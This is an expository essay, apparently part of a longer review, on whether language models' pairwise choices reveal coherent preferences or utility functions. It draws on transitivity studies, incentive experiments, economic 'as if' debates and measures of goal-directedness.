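Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, question whether one ranking with some noise can explain a language model's choices. They tested seven models whose weights are public, with between 7 and 35 billion parameters, on four tasks. Each task has 50 items, and each model compared every pair. Two tasks have correct answers. They ask which of two US cities has more people and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. The other two ask which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit. The last task comes from the Moral Machine, an earlier experiment that put such dilemmas to human volunteers.

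Their test uses a condition called *strong stochastic transitivity*. If a model chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, it must choose x over z at least as often as the more frequent of those two choices. Suppose it chooses x over y 70% of the time, y over z 70% and x over z 60%. The condition fails by 10 percentage points, because the last figure should be at least 70%. This happens even though there is no cycle and the ranking x, y, z correctly predicts the more common choice for each pair.

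The accuracy score in *Utility Engineering* measures only whether the utilities predict the more common answer for each pair, while the transitivity test also depends on how much more common that answer is. This difference explains how Mazeika and colleagues could find an accurate fit where Chawla and colleagues find a failure.

To measure the failures, Chawla and colleagues ordered the items by average win rate and calculated the average shortfall over all sets of three. Even a chooser with a single ranking would show some shortfall by chance, so as a benchmark they fitted a curve that turns the difference between two items' average win rates into a probability of choosing one over the other. They required only that the curve never fall as the difference grows and that it give even odds when the difference is zero. They then simulated 1,000 sets of answers from it.

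The real shortfalls were significantly larger than the simulated ones in nearly every case. The choices of GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI model, even formed a cycle. It usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

Averaging over different wordings or orders could produce such failures, just as combining the three travellers' rankings created a cycle. The researchers used four versions of each prompt, showed each pair in both orders and labelled the items with random letters. When they repeated the test separately for each combination of prompt and order, the excess shortfalls remained significant, though some were small. The typical excess was 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations.

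The benchmark assumes that the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every item. The Thurstonian model in *Utility Engineering* doesn't assume this, because each outcome has its own variance. Suppose three outcomes have means of 2, 1 and 0. The first has a variance of 4, perhaps because its description is vague, and the others have variances of 0.125. The formula gives these probabilities:

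| Choice | Probability |
|---|---|
| First over second | 69% |
| Second over third | 98% |
| First over third | 84% |

Strong stochastic transitivity requires the last figure to be at least 98%, so the condition fails even though there is only one ranking. Different variances could therefore explain some of the failures, but not the cycle of the athlete, the executive and the old woman, because in a Thurstonian model the outcome with the higher mean always wins more than half the time.

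Chawla and colleagues propose that each language model has several orderings and uses one of them for each comparison. The chance of choosing item i over item j is then

P(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) e^θᵢₖ / (e^θᵢₖ + e^θⱼₖ)].

Here πₖ is the probability that the model uses ordering k, θᵢₖ is the score of item i in that ordering, and αₖ is the chance that the model ignores the scores and decides by tossing a fair coin. For example, suppose a model uses one ordering 60% of the time and a second ordering 40% of the time. With the first, it tosses a coin 20% of the time and otherwise chooses i 90% of the time, so it chooses i with probability 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82. With the second, it never tosses a coin and chooses i 25% of the time. Its overall probability of choosing i is 0.6 × 0.82 + 0.4 × 0.25, or about 59%.

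They allowed up to five orderings and counted how many each model effectively used. Two orderings used equally often count as 2, while two used 90% and 10% of the time count as about 1.4. On the Moral Machine, the count was 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, 3.86 for GPT-OSS 20B and 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B. In tests on simulated data, the method recovered up to four orderings well but was less reliable with five, so the highest counts are the least certain.

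Extra orderings do not always reflect competing values. DeepSeek-R1 14B had a count of about 3 for city populations. Denver, the 19th largest US city, came third in two of its orderings and 41st in its most common one. The researchers call this "structured confusion". They think separate orderings on the Moral Machine can reflect different systems of value, as those found among people seem to. The most common ordering in the human data, with a weight of 59%, favours children and pregnant women, while another, with 26%, favours people of high status.

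A model with five orderings has many more parameters than a model with one, so it will nearly always fit the same data better. To allow for this, the researchers held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. In most cases, the mixture predicted at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry ordering. The gains were largest for half-lives and the Moral Machine, and small or absent for jokes and populations. The researchers didn't compare the mixture with a Thurstonian model that gives each item its own variance, so unequal variances might still explain the gains.

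One ordering was enough in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, including every task except jokes for Gemma 4 31B and every task except the Moral Machine for the older Gemma 3 12B. But the transitivity test showed excess shortfalls in these cases too. A single ordering in the researchers' formula satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, so something other than multiple orderings must be causing these shortfalls. The researchers acknowledge that they can't distinguish a mixture of orderings from noise that is correlated across comparisons, and that nobody has independently confirmed that the orderings exist inside the models. They use "preference" only in the "as if" sense.

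The results are compatible with random utility in the wider sense that economists use. A language model that draws an ordering at random and picks the higher-ranked item still fits a random utility model, as does the person whose ranking of three gambles changed from day to day. But the mixture is evidence against using one fixed ranking, plus a little noise, to represent the language model's preferences.

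We could test the idea further by asking a language model for several comparisons in one reply. If it draws one ordering for the whole reply, its answers should be transitive within each reply even when the totals over many replies are not. Transitive answers would not be conclusive, though, because a model can also read its earlier answers and make its later ones consistent with them.

Model size might explain why some of these findings seem to conflict with the claim that coherence grows with scale. Mazeika and colleagues tested some models much larger than any in the mixture study. Gemma 4 31B, one of the largest models in that study, needed only one ordering for three of its four tasks. But Qwen 3.6 35B is slightly larger and had a count of 2.85 on the Moral Machine, so size can't be the whole explanation.

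### Preferences that don't work as incentives

A person who prefers one prize to another will usually work harder for it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether this is also true of language models. They first fitted Thurstonian utilities for seven models in four areas: saving the lives of people of different religions, saving the lives of people of different nationalities, saving the lives of animals of different species, and enacting various policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model in every area.

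They then asked each model to write essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models judged which piece was better without seeing the promised outcome.

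Zhou and Ackerman ran the same comparison with other changes to the prompt:

| Version expected to differ | Compared with | Share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked prize | Low-ranked prize | 51.2% |
| Appeal to make a strong effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful prize | No stated prize | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. The preferred prize reliably helped in none of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the direct appeal helped in 25. The appeal also measurably changed the writing, for example by making essays longer and their arguments deeper.

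This makes several mundane explanations unlikely. The models could write better, and the judges could notice when they did. The models also weren't ignoring the prize altogether, because a harmful one made their work worse. Larger gaps in utility didn't produce larger differences in quality. Letting the models reason before writing made no difference in the essay task, where the researchers tried it.

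The average result also rules out a large effect of this kind of prize on this kind of writing. The interval suggests that preferred prizes raised the share of wins by at most about four percentage points, if at all. This is some reassurance for anyone worried that GPT-4o's exchange rate between nationalities would affect its work.

But the experiment tested only one way a preference could affect behaviour. In three of the four areas, even the low-ranked prize saved lives, so a model could value both prizes enough to do its best for either. Zhou and Ackerman answer that a highly ranked prize didn't produce better work than a prompt with no stated prize. This is a strong reply if the models treated the prize as real, but a model that treated the sponsor as fictional would have no reason to work harder, whatever it preferred. The direct appeal to try harder doesn't test this, because a model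 can follow it without treating the competition as real.

The harmful prizes complicate the result too. The researchers chose them because developers had probably trained models to avoid such things, and didn't check how each model ranked them. The prizes may have triggered a trained response to harmful requests, or they may have been bad enough for the models to work against them. If the second explanation is right, preferences do affect quality when an outcome ranks low enough. The researchers could check this by fitting utilities to the harmful prizes as well.

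Preferences may also affect which action a model chooses without affecting how well it carries it out. *When do LLM preferences predict downstream behavior?* (2026), by Katarina Slama and colleagues, which Zhou and Ackerman cite, found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and their patterns of refusal, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Advising someone where to donate is much closer to a forced choice than writing a translation is. A utility function could therefore help predict a language model's advice even if it doesn't help predict the quality of its translations.

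There is also some evidence that effort can depend on a prize. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports an experiment in which models worked through a multi-step task that led to a donation, and how long they persisted depended on who would receive it. A model that persists is putting in effort to get an outcome, so its persistence is closer to what a shopper reveals by spending money. To connect the result with fitted utilities, we would need to know whether models persist longer for the recipients they choose in pairwise comparisons. If they do, the gap that Zhou and Ackerman found may be specific to writing quality.

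### When the question changes

A utility function fitted to one kind of choice can also fail to predict another kind. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares preferences inferred from standard one-off questions with preferences inferred from play in strategic games. The models seemed to care more about their partner's payoff and about the environment in the one-off questions than in the games. A function fitted to the questions would therefore predict too much generosity in the games.

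Language models can give inconsistent answers even to two questions about the same purchase. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six language models a description of a person's tastes and asked for judgements in dollars on that person's behalf. Suppose a model estimates that the person would pay up to $400 for one flight and $450 for another, and both cost $300. The second is the better deal by $50, so the model should also answer $50 when asked how much the second flight's price could rise before the person had no preference between them. If it answers $80, no single set of dollar values fits all three answers.

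Ford and colleagues asked each model 300 such questions about flights, apartments and hotels, 15 times each. They then found the dollar values that best fitted the average answers. The remaining error was 1.6% to 6.1% of the typical price for flights and apartments, and 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels. They divided the questions for each model into nine groups. Five of the six models failed the consistency test in all nine, and the sixth failed in four. Depending on the model, the answers to the two ways of asking clearly favoured different offers in up to an eighth of the comparisons.

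The test assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the person whatever she buys, which may not be true of someone on a tight budget. It also concerns what a model says about somebody else's preferences. Even so, if a program asks a language model for such figures and maximises a utility function built from them, its recommendation may depend on which question the programmer chose. People's stated willingness to pay also depends on the wording, and Ford and colleagues didn't test whether people do better.

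Some sensitivity to context is reasonable. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that the average language model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt gave a cue related to pleasure as when it gave a practical one. The largest effect came from describing the purchase as a special treat. These choices can still be coherent if we include the occasion in the description of the options, as we did with beer at breakfast. The smaller effect of paying with a gift card instead of from a bank account is harder to justify, unless the card can be spent only on certain things.

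Buchanan and Foster asked twelve language models to choose between investments described only by their average return and their risk. The models' rankings were almost perfectly transitive, and every model was averse to risk, though some much more than others. But moving an investment to another position in the list could change the value a model attached to it, and adding a third, clearly worse investment could change how strongly a model favoured one of the original two over the other.

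These effects changed the strength of the models' preferences more than their order, so they mattered mainly when two investments were nearly tied. They are weaker evidence against random utility than a successful decoy would be. Suppose a model splits its choices 50–50 between two investments, and a new investment then takes 10 percentage points from one of them, leaving them at 50–40. Fixed Bradley–Terry scores can't produce this change, but other random utility models can.

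Buchanan and Foster also showed that developers can give a model a utility function on purpose. They chose a utility function for investments with a set level of risk aversion, then trained an open model further until its choices closely matched that level. Anyone using such a model to invest would still need to check whether its choices stay the same when the investments appear in a different order.

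## What coherent choices are evidence of

A chooser with no preferences would almost never give consistent answers to a long list of questions. Suppose a program compares every pair of ten items and tosses a fair coin each time. There are 45 pairs, so it could give 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, different sets of answers. Only 10! = 3,628,800 of these form a consistent ranking, one for each order in which we can list the items. The probability of a consistent ranking is therefore

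10!/2⁴⁵ ≈ 0.0000001,

or about one in ten million.

When a person or a language model ranks ten items consistently, something has to explain it, but the explanation can be very simple. A program that always picks the item whose name comes first in the alphabet will also choose consistently across all 45 pairs. So will a pair of scales, if the items are stones of different weights and we count the heavier stone in each pair as the choice, although neither the program nor the scales want anything. Any process that gives each item its own stable score and picks the item with the higher score is coherent, whatever the score measures.

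### Six explanations of the same orders

Suppose a hospital has ten glove suppliers. Two of them quote for each order, and every pair comes up once over a year. An auditor finds that all 45 choices fit a single ranking of the suppliers.

The buyer may have evaluated the suppliers herself, by estimating what their gloves cost and how often they tear. Or she may have taken her scores from a trade magazine's league table that other buyers also use. Language models may resemble her in this second case, since they learn from much of the same writing as each other. She may also not care who gets the order, but have to follow a spending rule that forbids accepting the more expensive of two quotes.

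The orders could fit a ranking even without a consistent buyer. Dozens of wards may have chosen erratically, with a slight preference for cheaper gloves, while the auditor recorded only the majority's choice for each pair of options. The hospital may have kept replacing buyers whose habits proved expensive, while new buyers copied those who stayed. Or the auditor may have dismissed the orders that didn't fit as mistakes.

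We can tell these explanations apart by changing something:

| Explanation | Change | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's own evaluation | The top supplier's gloves start to tear | She drops the supplier when she finds out |
| League table | The top supplier's gloves start to tear | She keeps ordering until the magazine changes its scores |
| Spending rule | The hospital abolishes the rule | The ranking disappears |
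| Averaging | The auditor looks at a single ward | Its orders are erratic |
| Selection | Prices change | Buyers keep their old habits until the hospital replaces them |
| Auditor's fitting | A new year of orders comes in | The ranking predicts them badly |

Another test is to change the incentives. If the hospital pays a bonus for reducing tears, a buyer who evaluates suppliers has a reason to learn more about them, but the bonus won't affect her choices if the spending rule determines them. Language models did badly on a similar test, in which they did not write better for prizes they ranked highly.

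Several explanations may be true at once. A buyer may follow the league table because she thinks it is the easiest way to get good gloves. If so, she will stop using it when she learns that the magazine takes bribes, whereas someone who follows it out of habit will keep using it.

### How far each result shifts the odds

A *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a result favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the result under the first explanation, divided by its probability under the second. We multiply the prior odds of the first explanation against the second by this ratio to get the updated odds.

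Suppose, for illustration, that a buyer who evaluates suppliers herself has a 95% chance of producing a consistent ranking, allowing for slips, and a buyer who follows the league table has a 90% chance. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. An auditor who began with even odds should now think it 51% likely that the buyer evaluated the suppliers herself. If the alternative were coin tossing, the ratio would be about nine million. The consistency of the 45 orders is therefore overwhelming evidence against coin tossing, but it barely helps the auditor tell whether the buyer made her own evaluation or followed the league table.

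Suppose the top supplier's gloves start to tear, and a buyer who evaluates suppliers has an 80% chance of switching within a month, compared with 10% for one who follows the table. If the buyer switches, the likelihood ratio is 8, and the probability that she evaluates suppliers herself rises from 51% to 89%. If she doesn't, it falls to 19%. This assumes that, under each explanation, the consistency of her earlier orders doesn't affect her chance of switching.

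A buyer who evaluates suppliers might fail to switch because she hasn't heard about the tears. A system's behaviour in a new situation depends on its beliefs as well as its goals, and its past choices may not reveal those beliefs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Of every five patients, two have healthy blood pressure. Treatment 1 helps both of them, while treatment 2 helps only one. Each treatment also helps one of the other three patients, so an AI whose goal is to help as many people as possible chooses treatment 1.

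Suppose a second drug gives everyone healthy blood pressure. The AI may believe that treatment 1 would then help four patients in five and treatment 2 would help only one, or that treatment 1 would help two and treatment 2 would help four. Both beliefs fit everything that has happened so far, because they differ only about how the other three patients would respond once the drug had corrected their blood pressure. We therefore can't predict which treatment the AI will choose, even if we know its goal and that it always does what it thinks best.

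Bellot and colleagues also work out when past behaviour rules out some choices in a new situation. Roughly, this is more likely if the new condition was already common when the observer collected the data.

### Friedman's billiard player

Economists have long disagreed about whether differences in mechanism matter if the predictions are good. *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (Friedman 1953) is the classic source for the view that they don't. In a passage quoted by Evonomics, Friedman describes an expert billiard player whose shots we can predict by supposing that he makes "lightning calculations" from mathematical formulas. We can trust the prediction without believing that he does this, because he wouldn't be an expert unless he could somehow reach nearly the same result.

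The argument works best for the kinds of shots that made the player an expert. On a sloping table, a player who really used the formulas could adjust at once, but one who relied on practice would probably miss for a while. According to Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer, the philosopher Daniel Hausman objected that judging theories only by their predictions leaves them unable to guide research into new circumstances.

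Friedman's argument relies on a kind of selection, since we call people experts only if they play well. The economist Armen Alchian had applied selection to firms in 1950. As Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer explain, he argued that firms survive if they make a profit, whether through good decisions, luck, imitation or trial and error. The profit doesn't have to be the largest possible.

Suppose some bakeries charge £2 for a loaf, some £3 and some £4, and their weekly profits are £200, £500 and £300 respectively. All of them survive, although only those charging £3 maximise profit. If rents rise by £400 a week, the bakeries charging £2 and £4 make losses and close. The remaining bakers all charge the most profitable price, even if none of them has compared prices. If customers later become willing to pay more and £4 becomes the most profitable price, bakers who don't compare prices will go on charging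 £3 until somebody happens to try £4.

*Gary Becker's irrational agents still find an equilibrium* (Murray, 2024) applies the same idea to housing. Patient owners will pay the most for property, so they end up owning it, and a model with one rational owner can describe a market of many irrational ones. Murray quotes Becker's remark that households behave "not only 'as if' they were rational but also 'as if' they were irrational". People buy less of a good when its price rises, and Becker's point was that this, the main evidence for the first claim, supports the second equally well.

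Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer use this to argue that utility maximisation fails Friedman's standard. Economists leave hair colour out of their models because it wouldn't improve the predictions, so if consumers without preferences produce the same demand curves, economists should leave preferences out too. This is a good argument if economists only need to explain why demand curves slope downwards, but Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer accept that economic theory has other implications. The Dutch participants who each faced 25 budgets were far more consistent than random choosers would have been, and averaging over many people can't explain that.

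### Choice patterns or states of mind

Even if preferences are useful in a theory, we can still ask what they are. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer hold that, in economics, a statement about someone's preferences describes only what she would choose. On their view, brain recordings can't refute an economic model, because the model doesn't describe the brain. Economists can therefore ignore the dispute over whether the brain has a common scale of value.

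Hausman defends the opposite view, that preferences are comparative evaluations in the mind, which lead to choices only in combination with beliefs. If the hospital's buyer orders gloves that tear because she hasn't heard about the problem, her order doesn't show that she prefers gloves that tear. Thoma has replied to objections of this kind that we may need to know a chooser's beliefs to describe her options. We could describe the buyer's option as "gloves she believes to be sound". Her preferences can still be patterns in her choices among options described this way.

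Manners raise a similar problem. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer retell an example from the economist Amartya Sen in which a boy offers a friend the choice of two apples and is upset when she takes the bigger one. She asks which he would have taken, and he says the smaller one. "Well, you got what you wanted then," she replies. The boy would have chosen the small apple out of politeness, but he wanted the big one. To make his preferences match his choices, we would have to distinguish taking a small apple from being left with one. That distinction would predict his behaviour but wouldn't explain why he is upset.

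Dietrich and List compare preferences and beliefs with electrons, which nobody observes directly but which physicists treat as real because their best theories include them. Okasha thinks the right interpretation of utility depends on our purpose. He prefers to treat utilities as psychologically real when we use decision theory to describe what people do, but argues that we need the behaviourist interpretation when we use the theory to say what they ought to do.

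In a reply to Grace, Richard Ngo compared utility with the "health points" of characters in computer games, who die when their points run out. Another reader, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought a real measure like this would greatly help doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed that it might, but said it would be a bad guide for someone designing an artificial liver, who needs to know about cells and tissues. He thinks utilities may similarly be useful in economics but misleading to people trying to predict how an AI system's mind will work.

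This disagreement is partly about what to call a preference, but it also affects what counts as evidence. Brain recordings and people's reports about themselves can be direct evidence of preferences if preferences are states of mind, but if preferences are patterns of choice, such evidence matters only if it helps predict further choices. Both sides can accept evidence from a test in a new situation.

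### Why simplicity does not settle a system's goals

Even unlimited tests of this kind cannot reveal everything. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a *reward function*, which represents how much she values each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which includes all her skills and biases and turns the reward function into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour the two produce together.

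Suppose the hospital's buyer always orders the cheaper gloves. Her behaviour fits at least four descriptions:

- She wants to save money and is good at it.
- She wants to waste money, but always does the opposite of what would achieve this.
- She has no goals, and her planner would produce these orders whatever she wanted.
- She wants to place exactly these orders, and always does what she wants.

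The last description uses the same trick as Shah's utility function for the twitching robot. Observing new situations won't help us choose between the four descriptions, because they all imply the same behaviour in every possible situation. If prices changed, a saver would switch to the new cheapest supplier, and so would a perfectly incompetent waster.

We can't identify the right description by picking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any description that fits the buyer must contain enough information to work out her behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour. But we can build the last two descriptions by adding a few lines to a program for her behaviour, so they are among the simplest that fit. A few more lines can also turn the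 saver into the incompetent waster, by reversing the sign of the reward function and making the planner reverse it back, so those two are about equally simple.

The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, in which these steps are short. Someone could design a language in which the sensible description is a single character long.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that a sensible description of a person is more complex than the trivial ones, because it would have to specify all her biases in detail. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes. Participants asked about Allais's lotteries gave different answers about which choices were rational, and some changed their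 minds after hearing an argument.

A program that mistook the buyer for someone who wants to waste money but is bad at it might help her overspend. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that to avoid this mistake, we need assumptions about people's goals or competence that we can't learn from behaviour alone. They think people must already share some such assumptions, because we often agree about what others want.

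Such assumptions can be modest. If we assume that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, we can reject the incompetent waster. This assumption doesn't rule out the buyer who wants to place exactly these orders, since she always succeeds. To exclude her, we also have to assume that goals concern the results of actions, such as the hospital's costs, rather than the actions themselves.

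### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues include a restriction of this kind in their measure of goal-directedness. The observer first chooses which results the utility function may depend on, such as whether a mouse gets the cheese. If utility could depend on the system's own actions, every system that behaved predictably would get the highest score. They therefore say that scoring a language model on its own text would not be very informative.

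One test of the measure used a simulated world of 40 squares, where a program had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. Enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four lowered the score of the best possible behaviour. More ways of behaving led to success, so success was weaker evidence that the program was aiming for the goal. For the same reason, passing a spending test is weak evidence of utility maximisation if random shoppers usually pass it.

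Another version of the measure searched for the utility function that best predicted the program's moves, and its score stayed high as the goal grew. The program always went to the nearest goal square, so a utility function that rewarded only that square predicted its moves better than the one the researchers had given it. A high score on this version shows that some goal predicts the behaviour well, but not that the system was built or trained to pursue that goal.

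MacDermott and colleagues point out that their measure covers only the situations a system encounters. Two nearly identical systems could get very different scores if different first moves led them into different situations. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a true goal should still predict behaviour when the situation changes, while a spurious one may not.

Rajcic and Søgaard, who deny that any such measure is objective, also tested whether a neural network's goal can be detected from its weights. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from the weights which task a network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They take this as evidence that networks don't encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. They admit that the result may instead reflect a weakness in the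 classifier. A method that examined what the networks do while running might have succeeded.

A system may also fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore scores a model's performance on a scale where 0 is random performance and 1 is what the model could achieve by making full use of its abilities. Suppose a model is building a tower from blocks that it can't measure very accurately. If random stacking would give a height of 10 centimetres, full use of its abilities would give 50 and it reaches 40, it has gained 30 of the 40 centimetres possible and scores 0.75. A score above 1 would mean that the researchers had underestimated its abilities. The score measures how fully a model uses its abilities on a task it is given, so it can't show which goals the model would pursue without a set task.

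In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a model's behaviour and examined its internal activity. They asked the model, GPT-OSS 20B, to find its way through grids of squares to a goal. It made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. A model that had only memorised certain routes would probably have done worse after such changes.

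Other changes showed that something besides the goal influenced the model. When it needed a key to open a door, it found the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. It may have learned elsewhere that keys are worth collecting. The utility function that fits its behaviour on the plain grids, where only reaching the goal matters, would not have predicted this.

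Arghal and colleagues then trained classifiers to read the model's internal activity while it worked. The classifiers recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. This is closer to evidence of maximising by mechanism than a record of moves could be. But *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that we still lack definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to measure either in an AI system, so it is unclear how much such a map establishes.

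A model can have an internal map of the grid without using it, just as a neuron can track value without influencing a monkey's choice. A more direct test would be to change the goal's position on the internal map, leave the real grid unchanged, and see whether the model heads for the new position. According to Arghal and colleagues, earlier researchers found that a model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello had an internal picture of the board that affected its predictions.
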